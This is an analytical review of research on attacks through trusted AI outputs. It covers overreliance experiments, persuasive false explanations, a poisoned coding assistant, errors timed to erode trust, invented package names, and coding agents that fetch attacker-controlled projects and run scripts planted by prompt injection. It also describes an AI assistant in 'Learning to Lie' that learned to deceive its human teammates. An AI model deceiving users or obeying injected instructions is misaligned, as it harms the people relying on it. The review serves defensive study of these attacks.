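In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The second experiment replaced the live model with stored wrong answers to rule out technical failures, and the gap widened to 44% without the AI and 3% with it. When nothing was at stake, people with access to the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. People with access answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI also replaced correct answers that people would have given by themselves. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

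Participants in later experiments earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for typing "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only for someone more than 50% likely to be right. In the version that repeated this rule before each of the six questions, people without the AI got 27% right and 32% wrong and declined 41%, losing an average of half a cent per question. People with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and declined 8%, losing an average of 6 cents per question.

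Money changed behaviour a little. In that experiment, participants with money at stake asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without, and declined 8% of the questions, compared with 2%. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in search summaries and writing tools. Without stakes, people declined 1% of the questions when the answer appeared and 35% when it did not. With stakes, they declined 7% and 39%. The effect evidently did not depend on people choosing to seek advice.

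### Is it irrational to follow the advice?

Somebody who follows an assistant that is right 95% of the time will be wrong the other 5%, and that alone does not show poor judgement. Shaw and Nave grant that deferring to a better-performing system can be the best policy, and their results support this more than the phrase "cognitive surrender" suggests. The assistant was wrong on about half of the puzzles, so participants who had access to it solved about 51% overall, slightly more than the 45.8% solved by people working alone. Access to the assistant did not lower total accuracy, but it changed which puzzles people got wrong, which is enough for an attacker who can choose where the assistant fails.

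Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice almost always wrong to meet this objection, so participants who followed it were not benefiting from a reliable tool. This shows that deferring to the AI hurt their performance, but not that it was unreasonable, because nobody had warned them that this AI was bad at film details. Several stronger models the researchers tried often got most of the six questions right, so a person used to those models had some reason to expect a correct answer.

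The experiments with feedback address that gap better. Participants who had watched an adviser fail four times knew it was unreliable, yet 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer followed it. Only 21% of those who were confident in a right answer did so, which was not significantly more than Jones and colleagues would expect from chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence of an outright reasoning error among people with no firm view of their own, but weak evidence of one among other people. Participants also lost no money by following the adviser.

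Overreliance can be rational, but people overrely on AI only when they could feasibly have checked its output. The experiments are less informative about overreliance than they appear from their headline figures, because participants could check the advice only by thinking harder. Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources when they answered the original questions, and excluded people who admitted doing so. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids. An office worker who can look up an invoice in ten seconds has a much better check, and these studies do not measure how often people would use it.

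Giving participants mostly wrong advice also has drawbacks as a research method. If following the AI is nearly always a mistake, a participant who rejects everything scores very well, and the study cannot detect that the same habit would lead to under-reliance at work. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. If they did, much of the change would be welcome, because they would be giving correct answers instead. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments were also unusual because they tried to persuade people of falsehoods. That makes them closer to a compromised assistant than to one that makes an honest mistake, even though participants were not told of any attack.

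### Advice in an organisation's name

People might be warier of a company's chatbot than of a general assistant because the company has something to sell, but they might also trust it more because a company ought to know its own policies. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research and found few direct studies. Researchers have yet to test properly whether people are more sceptical of such advisers.

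Their review is more useful for distinguishing scepticism, verification and reliance. A customer may suspect that a refund policy sounds wrong (scepticism), look for it on the company's website (verification), and then claim or not claim the refund (reliance). Any of these can occur without the others. The customer might be suspicious but too busy to look, or might look and find an outdated page. Doubt also didn't end reliance for the students who resisted individual falsehoods but went on trusting their adviser. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies, nearly all of which measured reliance. By their count, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. When people in an experiment follow wrong advice, the results therefore don't usually show whether they never doubted it or doubted it and failed to check.

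Low reliance does not prove healthy scepticism either. The review describes a study of 1,298 people by Bean and colleagues, in which language models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources of information, so much of the benefit of the models' accuracy was lost in the conversations.

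### The history of automation bias

Psychologists described automation bias in the 1990s, mainly through research on aircraft cockpits. They distinguished errors of omission, missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, from errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and people without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

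*Automation* examined whether people would have missed those problems even without an aid, out of general complacency. It compared performance on identical events with and without an aid, and traced the errors of omission to the aid's presence. The aid modestly improved performance on the events where it did not err. Shaw and Nave found a similar pattern when people solved puzzles with a chatbot, whose help usually improved their answers but made them worse when it was wrong.

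Clinical evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists have for years used software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. *The message matters* summarises research showing that radiologists miss fewer cancers when the software marks them correctly, but when it fails to mark a cancer, they miss it more often than they would without the software.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this effect in professionals. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among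 very experienced ones, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped much more here than self-rated expertise did in Jones and colleagues' quizzes, but the very experienced radiologists still lost almost half of their accuracy. Because the product was simulated and the radiologists worked under test conditions, these figures do not give the error rate of a working clinic.

In a more recent simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and separately chose how to manage each patient. Wrong AI estimates had no significant effect on their classifications. But in 19.4% of the cases they classified correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to match the AI's mistake. This suggests that experiments that record only people's judgments can miss the effect of wrong advice on their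 actions, which are usually what an attacker cares about.

### From quizzes to work

Only the medical studies tested people on their own profession, and they were small or simulated. Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, whose average age was about 21. Their fourth, and most of the other recent experiments, drew heavily on adults recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. None of these people risked a job, a patient or a company's network by being wrong. When researchers offered 10 or 20 cents for a right answer, participants relied somewhat less on bad advice. Larger stakes might therefore reduce overreliance further, at least among employees who would bear some of the loss.

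The tasks were also unlike most work with AI. Each question had one right answer, and the researchers chose questions that people find difficult or that invite a particular mistake. A programmer reviewing generated code can catch errors more easily by running it, reading the documentation or asking a colleague. But finding an error in hundreds of lines is harder than judging a single sentence. Because of these differences, we cannot infer from the 67% in Jones and colleagues' experiment how likely an engineer is to run a malicious command.

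Exposure was also short. Participants had five conversations, seven puzzles or six film questions in one sitting, and the AI was wrong often enough for the researchers to collect plenty of errors. A worker may use the same assistant for months and see hundreds of good answers before an attacker plants a bad one. Two-thirds of one group of students abandoned something they knew after only four good answers with feedback. It is still unknown how people respond to the first hostile output after a thousand good ones.

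## Experiments in which an attacker manipulates trust

An attacker who wants people to accept a false output has to keep their trust high while the model is wrong, and one who wants an organisation to abandon a working model has to push trust below what the model's performance justifies. Researchers have tested both kinds of manipulation on people.

### Changing only the explanation

In an adversarial explanation attack, the attacker leaves the model's wrong answer unchanged and controls the explanation that comes with it. The attacker only needs to control the text that reaches the user, perhaps through a malicious browser add-on, and does not have to change the model's parameters or training data.

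Researchers tried this on 205 people recruited at an American university and through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of academic and professional knowledge, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Ten answers were right, with valid explanations, and 30 were wrong, with explanations supporting the wrong answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

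Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, wrote the explanations under instructions to assume that the given answer was correct and to persuade the reader of it. The researchers varied four features:

| Feature | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Steps, analogy, key factors, what would have changed the answer, stated uncertainty, a new way of framing the question, or a plain statement |
| Evidence | Citations and statistics, equations, or a general appeal to patterns the model had learned |
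| Tone | Flattering, empathetic or neutral |
| Format | Visual emphasis or plain prose |

These options make 126 combinations. Smaller models then checked that each explanation followed its assigned style and rated how convincing it sounded. The researchers discarded the weakest explanations. A real attacker could test explanations in advance the same way.

One sample question asked what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI chose upward movement of the epiglottis, although the epiglottis folds down. In its explanation, the AI compared the epiglottis to a "smart lid" and cited a real physiology textbook with its ISBN. A reader who looked up the book would have found that it exists, but would have had to read the relevant pages to discover the error.

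The researchers measured the attack's success with a "trust miscalibration gap". For a question q and a style of explanation s, it is

ΔT(q, s) = E[T(u, q, e_A)] − E[T(u, q, e_B)]

Here T is the trust rating given by user u, e_A is the attacker's explanation of a wrong answer, e_B is a valid explanation of a right one, and E means the average over users. If people can tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap is well below zero. A gap of zero means that they trust both equally, and a positive gap means that they trust the wrong answers more. The same two averages also give a trust-retention ratio:

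retention = average trust under attack ÷ average trust without an attack

In about 65% of the ratings, participants said they had relied mainly on the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of −0.06 that could easily be due to chance. Retention was 99%.

That result excludes participants who had other information to rely on. Those who said they had relied on their own knowledge rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 on average and in right ones at 5.76. Across all ratings, the averages were 4.43 and 4.81, a gap of −0.38, so wrong answers retained 92% of the trust given to right ones. People did notice some of the errors. The ratio also overstates the attack's success because the scale starts at 1, so participants with no trust in the wrong answers would still have "retained" 21%.

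### Which explanations worked, and on whom

Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone generally did better than flattery or sympathy. The most successful combination, which had citations, a neutral tone and visual emphasis, produced a gap of +0.91. The researchers conclude that these attacks work best when they resemble expert communication.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the ranking of combinations. If the ratings of wrong answers were spread evenly, each combination would have only about 45. Combinations with equations had fewer, because the researchers used equations only for mathematics and logic. These combinations fill five of the top ten places and all of the bottom ten. Small samples often produce extremely high or low averages, so an attacker could not count on a gap of 0.91.

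On easy questions, wrong answers scored 3.69 for trust and right ones 4.98, but on hard questions wrong answers scored about 0.2 points higher than right ones. Participants also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in the health sciences (5.10 against 4.76) and in business (5.07 against 4.56), but they trusted wrong answers much less in mathematics, history and law. A persuasive explanation is evidently most useful to an attacker when readers cannot judge the answer for themselves.

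Younger and less educated participants distinguished least between right and wrong answers. The difference was 0.14 points among people aged 18 to 24 and about half a point or more in every older group. It was 0.2 to 0.3 points among people without a bachelor's degree and 0.5 to 0.6 among graduates. Many of the youngest participants were probably students who had not yet graduated, so age and education may largely measure the same thing.

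The researchers also describe people with high initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable, but their data support this less well. Among participants who strongly trusted AI beforehand, the average fell the most, from 5.78 for right answers to 4.61 for wrong ones. But the average for wrong answers was higher, at 4.80, among participants who only "somewhat" trusted it. The strongly trusting group seems to have contained only about five people.

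Trust declined slowly, by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over all 40. Although three-quarters of the answers were wrong, participants' general attitude to AI barely changed. About 10% went from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, and about 11% went from neutral to somewhat trusting.

The researchers also found that trust fell to around 2 after ten "detected" attacks in a row and rose above 5.8 after ten harmless explanations. But they inferred detection from the trust ratings themselves, counting 1 to 3 as detected and 5 to 7 as undetected. Long runs would therefore come mostly from people who rate everything low or everything high, so this is poor evidence that trust collapses or recovers.

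### Does reported trust predict action?

Participants in that experiment didn't have to act on any answer. Most of the average ratings are near the middle of the scale, and a rating of 4.5 doesn't show whether a participant would approve a payment or take a medicine.

Some evidence links trust to behaviour. *Adjust for Trust (2025)* reports that adapting explanations to a user's current level of trust cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, citations increased people's trust even when they were random, but trust fell when people checked them. An invented citation may therefore increase trust mainly among readers who don't check it.

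Adding a plausible explanation doesn't always help an attacker, since it can fail to change behaviour or even backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Some participants also saw "bogus explanations", which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation, and tended towards their own intuitive choices. People have opinions about pop songs, so they may have resisted the AI more than they would on a question about anatomy.

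### Developers with a poisoned coding assistant

Stronger evidence about behaviour comes from programmers who had to hand in finished code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) began with an online survey of 238 people, nearly 90% of them students, although most had been paid to program. The survey covered code completion, which suggests the next piece of a line as the programmer types, and code generation, which writes a passage of code from a description in English. About half (50.8%) said they always or often trusted completion tools, and 12.2% said the same of generation tools. Only three people mentioned security as a reason for distrust. In a follow-up by email, 91.9% of those who replied had not heard of poisoning attacks on these tools.

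The researchers then recruited 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' experience. Ten worked with a poisoned completion tool, ten with a poisoned generation tool and ten without an assistant. All 30 could search the web. To build the poisoned tools, the researchers further trained an open coding model, CodeGen, on examples of insecure code, which took about 28 hours on four graphics processors. These tools gave insecure suggestions when a request contained an ordinary technical term such as "sql query", and harmless ones otherwise. The researchers did not tell the developers about the poisoning.

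The developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database, and look up a website's network address. For encryption, the tools suggested writing the key into the program, where anyone who saw the code could read it, and using an outdated mode that leaves patterns in the data visible. For the other two tasks, they suggested code that would let an outsider insert commands through an ordinary input field.

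The table gives the share of developers in each group whose finished code had each flaw. The figures in brackets give the share who introduced the flaw by accepting a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw in the finished code | Poisoned generation | Poisoned completion | No assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed encryption key | 100% (90%) | 80% (40%) | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% (80%) | 30% (30%) | 11% |
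| Database open to injected commands | 90% (90%) | 80% (30%) | 90% |
| System open to injected commands | 70% (70%) | 50% (30%) | 20% |

Developers accepted far more bad code from the type of tool that the survey's respondents said they trusted less. The developers and the respondents were different people, so the comparison is loose, but how each tool fitted into the work seems to have mattered more than opinions about it. Developers with the generation tool asked it for a first draft and kept most of what it wrote. Those with the completion tool usually began with a web search. When they pasted in code from a website, the tool could not make its suggestion, and when they retyped code, they already knew what they wanted to write.

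The database result shows that counting vulnerable programs can miss an attack's effect. Nine in ten developers wrote a vulnerable query without any assistant, so the poisoned generator did not make that flaw more common. It did make the flaw predictable, because all nine vulnerable programs in the generation group contained the attacker's suggestion. The study also had no group with an unpoisoned assistant, so some of the difference between the groups could come from using a code generator at all. Oh and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot wrote for risky tasks were vulnerable.

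The researchers found no significant correlation between years of programming and resistance to the attack. Each group also included four security specialists, and none of the eight who had an assistant used a secure encryption key. Most of the specialists already knew about the dangers but said they had concentrated on making the program work in the time available. One tried to generate a random key, ran into errors and settled for the tool's fixed one. At the address lookup, two of the four specialists with the generation tool wrote secure code, compared with one of the six other developers. With the completion tool, only one of the four specialists did so, compared with four of the six others. These numbers are too small to show that expertise is useless, but knowing about a flaw did not ensure that a developer looked for it.

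Several developers tested their code by running it, and submitted it when they saw the expected output. This test could not expose the attack, because all but one of the programs for the three tasks worked. One developer rejected two bad suggestions because he doubted that the tool was reliable, and said he would have used them if he had known that it worked. Another avoided the tool on one task because starting with it made its code seem like "the only way to go".

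The experiment dates from early in AI-assisted programming, when a developer typed a request, read a short suggestion in a pop-up window and decided whether to use it. Its acceptance rates should not be applied to today's agents, which can write and run code before a developer sees it. The underlying problem probably remains, because a program can still pass every functional test and contain the flaw an attacker wanted.

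### Errors timed to destroy trust

An attacker who wants people to stop using a model needs it to make errors that users will notice. Lu et al. (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-Assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, studied how the timing of such errors affects trust and reliance. In an experiment with people making decisions with an AI's help, attacks reduced both most when they targeted tasks that people were highly confident they could solve themselves.

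This would work because a person who is sure of an answer recognises a contrary recommendation as an error and blames the model. If the question baffles them, they may accept the same error, and the attack then does not change their trust in the model.

The result does not quite fit the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which participants resisted several false answers but trusted the adviser less only if they received feedback. However, those questions were difficult, so participants seldom had good reason to be sure that the adviser was wrong.

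Lu et al. also built an algorithm that decides when to attack. It has to estimate trust from behaviour, because an attacker cannot see trust directly. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) describes one way to do this, using a hidden Markov model. In this model, a person is always in one of several unseen states of trust, moves between them with experience, and is more likely to follow the AI in some states than in others. The model predicted people's reliance in experiments better than the alternatives Li and colleagues tried.

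Suppose a user with high trust follows the AI in 90% of disagreements and a user with low trust in 40%. An attacker who initially considers both states equally likely sees the user follow the AI in three disagreements in a row. If trust has not changed, the probability that it is high is now 0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.4³), or 92%. If the user then rejects a recommendation, the estimate drops to 65%. The attacker can use these estimates to save the next error for when trust is probably high and the user is about to face an easy question, and to avoid introducing errors when the user is unlikely to follow the AI.

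In the evaluations by Lu et al., attackers who used the algorithm to time their attacks achieved more than those who followed simpler strategies. This is the closest experimental test of the loss of confidence that MITRE's definition of erosion describes, but it does not cover the repairs and manual work that the definition also includes. The attacker needs more access than someone who only poisons a dataset, because they must be able to cause errors on chosen tasks and observe how a particular user responds.

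Even if abandoning the model improves decisions because the user has better judgement, the attack still eliminates the time savings the organisation bought the model for.

### Opposite tactics

Fan and colleagues argue that each noticeable error both produces a wrong recommendation and warns the user that the model is unreliable. Once users stop relying on the model, as they did in the simulation of timed attacks, later attacks no longer influence their decisions. An attack on a human decision works only if the user accepts the model's wrong answer, so noticeable errors limit the attacker in a way that they would not in a fully automatic system.

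They add that security research has largely ignored this. They searched 9,275 papers on attacks of this type from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with the people who use the model.

Fan and colleagues' argument implies that an attacker would use different tactics for different kinds of work. When little is at stake, as in sorting email, people accept suggestions without much scrutiny, so an attacker can make larger or more frequent changes. In a slow, expensive decision such as approving a loan, the changes have to be subtler. In urgent work, Fan and colleagues expect people to skip their checks and follow the model.

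The evidence for this scheme is mixed. Some of the research they review found that people use AI more when errors have serious consequences, and findings on difficult tasks are inconsistent. Shaw and Nave's participants did not follow wrong advice more often under time pressure, but they were less able to correct it.

The argument's larger weakness is that it depends on users noticing errors. Participants in the explanation experiment saw 30 wrong answers out of 40, and their trust fell by only about 0.2 points. In the coding experiment, the programs worked, so the developers saw no reason to distrust the assistant. The limit that Fan and colleagues describe applies to an attacker who makes a navigation system send drivers into a lake, but it hardly restrains one who plants a flaw that users cannot see and can therefore attack repeatedly without reducing users' trust.

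The two goals therefore call for nearly opposite choices:

| The attacker's choice | To have a false output accepted | To have the model abandoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which tasks to corrupt | Hard ones, where users depend on the model | Easy ones, where users trust their own judgement |
| What the error looks like | It passes the user's usual check | It is plainly wrong |
| What explanation to give | Neutral and expert, with citations | None is needed, and a confident one may make the error more memorable |
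| What the user should do | Accept the output | Reject it and remember the failure |

The experiments best support the advice about which tasks to choose. They did not test how an attacker should use explanations to make people stop using the model, so the advice on that is a guess.

If an attacker makes a model produce an error that people are meant to accept, a reviewer who catches the error defeats the attack. But if the attacker wants people to abandon the model, the attack depends on reviewers catching the error. More careful checking can then make the attack more effective, unless someone also works out that the error was deliberate.

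An attacker may also need to maintain trust while exploiting it. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) put three people in a team with an AI assistant to answer trivia questions, without telling them that the assistant was hostile. The assistant learned to predict how its teammates' trust would change and used those predictions to steer the group towards worse decisions. The researchers tried one prediction method based on earlier theories of trust and another learned from data, and the assistant harmed the team with both. An assistant in that position has to give enough good answers to keep its influence and choose which bad answers are worth the loss of trust.

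## Demonstrated attacks through trusted outputs

An attacker can exploit a mistake that a model makes on its own, without having to win anyone's trust. The attacker finds the mistake in advance, puts something harmful where it leads, and waits for people or software to act on it. Other attacks require influence over what the model reads, for instance through a planted web page or an altered project file. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds on real assistants. Defenders cannot prevent the first kind by screening inputs for hostile text, because the model makes those mistakes on harmless inputs.

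### Invented packages

In what is usually called "slopsquatting", an attacker registers a package name that models invent, so that a developer or agent who follows a model's advice installs the attacker's code. The method works only if the model invents the same name repeatedly, since a name it invents once may never reach a second user.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often models invent package names and how often those names recur. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the package names against lists from the languages' public repositories, PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million package names, 440,445 (19.7%) referred to packages that did not exist, including 205,474 unique names. The rate averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

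The researchers then reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by repeating a prompt. However, 81% of the distinct names came from only one model each, so most would work against only that model.

The 19.7% figure is the share of false names among all the package names the models gave. Only about 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so the researchers also asked the models which packages each program or task required, and the figure includes those answers. It does not mean that one program in five would download a fake package. Spracklen and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, but the models they tested dated from 2023 and 2024.

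Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same kinds of question to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one such name. DeepSeek, the only open model, made up 4.8% of its package names, a rate no longer clearly different from those of the commercial models. The test did not cover the smaller open models that people run on their own computers, or agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

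On average, about 2.7% of the answers contained an invented name, which is a low risk for any one answer but adds up over a working week. If a developer's questions resemble the test questions and the errors are independent, the developer has a better than even chance of seeing at least one invented name within 26 answers.

All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of every model. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160 in fees to the model providers. Attackers cannot register some of the names because the repositories reserve or reject them. PyPI's security team and the security company Socket reviewed an earlier version of the list and found that an outsider could have registered 41 of its Python names and 12 of its 18 JavaScript names.

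That earlier version reported 127 shared names and higher error rates, and news reports still repeat those figures. Churilov corrected them in November 2026 after checking every name against the live repositories. Twenty-six of the names counted as invented were correct in the code, because the name a Python program uses to load a library can differ from the name of the package that contains it.

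A package name suggested by a model can exist and still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own machine and found that half of the suspicious names already belonged to packages on PyPI, which were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Churilov's method would not count a name as invented if its package existed before the model produced it. Yet such a name may be worse for the developer than an unregistered one, because the lookalike installs without the error message that an unregistered name would cause.

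### Names that somebody has registered

Churilov also found that, of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models invented them, 25 had been registered in the repositories about six months later. At least one of the 25 contained malware, and another was an empty package whose publisher described it as a reservation. For most of the rest, Churilov read only the metadata, which does not show why someone chose the name.

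If 2.7% of answers contain an invented name and somebody later registers 1.1% of those names, roughly one answer in 3,400 exposes the user to a registered name, whether the registration was malicious or harmless. The true figure could be higher because this calculation treats all names alike, while an attacker would pick the names that models repeat most often.

Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which provided some evidence on whether attackers use published lists. In the main comparison, nobody registered any of the 87 published names, while 2 of 101 similar unpublished names were registered. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. If about 1% of names are normally registered, the comparison could reliably have detected only a rise to at least 10.5%.

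At least 23 of the package names that the five models suggested had hosted malware before the test, which the repositories had since removed. This does not prove that the attackers had studied language models, because the attackers and the models may both have picked up names that were common in the same tutorials.

The same doubt applies to *unused-imports*. Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article from the security company Aikido, describes it as a malicious npm package that an assistant might name instead of the genuine *eslint-plugin-unused-imports*. It was still receiving 233 downloads a week in early February, but Durnas concedes that Aikido cannot prove what the attacker intended. The download figure is also not a count of victims, because automatic scanners and mirror sites download packages too.

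Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, describes a more direct case, in which an engineer at the software firm Softjourn was about to install a package that a coding agent had recommended. The engineer looked up its source code and found a project a few days old with almost no downloads. According to Churchill, an attacker had registered the invented name and filled the package with malicious code. The account matches the attack method exactly, but it is second-hand and unconfirmed, and the engineer caught the problem before installing the package.

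Attackers can register package names in bulk. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes an operation in August 2026 that spread 846 malicious packages over many disposable accounts. The names combined a few recurring terms, and Sonatype does not link them to model errors. Still, the campaign suggests that an attacker with a list of several hundred names invented by models would have little trouble publishing a package under each.

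Two harmless tests give better evidence that the last step works. In early 2024 Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent Python package called *huggingface-cli*, so he uploaded an empty package under that name. Durnas recounts that it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the false install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

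The other test began with a search for commands that mention unpublished packages. In January 2026, Eriksen registered one such name on npm, *react-codeshift*, which is apparently a blend of two real tools, *jscodeshift* and *react-codemod* (*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*). By then, 237 code repositories mentioned it. Eriksen traced them all to one batch of 47 AI-written "skills", instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Other people had copied the files, and one had translated them into Japanese, apparently without trying the command.

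Unused package names normally get a burst of downloads from scanners on the first day and then none. This one kept getting between one and four a day, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the skill files. However, download counts cannot distinguish an agent from a curious person, and the published figures cover less than a week. The evidence that the name was copied into skill files is stronger than the evidence that agents downloaded the package. Once the mistaken name was in the files, every agent that loaded the skill read it as an instruction, without a model having to invent it again or an attacker having to plant it.

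### Agents that fetch the wrong project

The same weakness affects other things that people request by name. Developers often remember a project's name but not which GitHub account owns it. If a developer asks an agent to download the project, the model has to supply the owner, and it may guess an account that nobody has registered.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked six models for the download command for 15 popular projects, 100 times each. The models gave a wrong address 0.9% of the time for five projects created between 2013 and 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten projects from 2025. Most of the newer projects had appeared too late to be in the models' training data, and the models guessed instead of declining to answer. In 27% of the answers about newer projects, the guessed owner did not exist, so an attacker could have opened an account under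 that name. The models often used the project's name as the owner's name, which an attacker could predict without asking any model.

Agents can correct these guesses by searching the web, but they don't always do so. In one set of trials, Cursor's command-line agent gave the right address 93.4% of the time when it searched and 0.9% of the time when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the trials that produced an address. Small changes in the wording of a request had large effects on how often the agent searched, and these effects differed between models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, the agent never searched when a user told it to download a project called librepods, but it searched in 80% of trials when the user asked it to print the command. With Gemini 3 Flash, it searched in 95% of trials for the first wording and 10% for the second.

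Spira and colleagues then carried out the whole attack. They registered the owner name that models most often invented for librepods, a project for using Apple's earphones with other companies' devices. In their copy of the project, they placed instructions for the agent to run a script that simulated the theft of access keys. They ran 20 trials with each of six coding assistants. In a second demonstration, they targeted general-purpose assistants that install skills on request, running ten trials for each combination of assistant and model.

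| Assistant and model | What the user requested | Trials in which it fetched the attacker's copy | Trials in which it ran the attacker's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | Project | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Project | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Project | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Project | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Project | 7 of 20 | 35% |
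| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Project | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | Skill | 10 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | Skill | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| ZeroClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The attack depends on two separate failures. The agent makes a predictable error and fetches the attacker's copy, and then a prompt injection in that copy gets the agent to run a script. Cursor's command-line agent fetched the attacker's copy in 17 trials but ran the script in only six of them. Fixing either failure would stop the attack. Neither failure requires the attacker to send the victim anything.

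These results show that the attack was possible on products people use, but not how often it happens. The researchers chose a project that the models largely attributed to the same wrong owner, and five successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 47%. The number of victims would also depend on how many people request a project by its bare name and whether an attacker registers that owner's name before someone else does. The researchers notified the affected companies before publication, so later versions of the products may behave differently.

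### Planted text that reaches users as advice

In other attacks, the model reads text that an attacker has written and repeats its content as its own answer, so any factual error may come from the text rather than the model. MITRE's catalogue lists one way to do this as "retrieval content crafting", which means writing a document so that a model will retrieve it in response to the questions the attacker cares about. The document may contain hidden instructions or only a false claim.

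A summary makes such a claim more credible by removing the signs readers use to judge a source. Someone who finds an unknown website through a search engine sees its address, its design and the competing results. In an assistant's answer, a claim from that website can appear in the same confident style as one from the manufacturer's manual. The claim may also influence later conversations if the assistant stores it in memory.

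MITRE treats links and citations as "trusted output components", parts of an answer that people take as signs of reliability and that an attacker can manipulate. People lost trust in random citations when they checked them, but an attacker designs a planted page to pass that check. A careful reader who follows an accurate citation to the page finds the claim confirmed in full, because the assistant took it from there. The reader can expose the falsehood only with a source that the attacker did not write.

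An attacker can also register a web address that models invent. The false citation then appears genuine, and the attacker does not need to influence the model's input.

In the PromptMink campaign, attackers wrote for language models as well as people. According to 張 (2026), in *幽靈依賴*, a Taiwanese news report, researchers link the campaign to Famous Chollima, a North Korean hacking group, and date its start to September 2025. The attackers published working packages with documentation designed to persuade language models to recommend them. Those packages then loaded others that contained the malware. Posts on Reddit, apparently by AI bots, praised the fake packages, so a developer looking for a second opinion could have found one from the same source. Because the packages exist, a model that recommends one is repeating an advertisement rather than inventing a name.

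An attacker who can alter a project's files can influence a coding agent's choice of packages more directly. Many coding agents read a rule file that describes how to work in the project and which libraries to prefer. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) presents an attack that adds a natural-sounding instruction to this file, so that the agent writes code that loads the attacker's package in place of a well-known one. The developer sees only a line of code that looks like the agent's own choice. "Hallucination" is a misleading name for this, because the agent is following an instruction.

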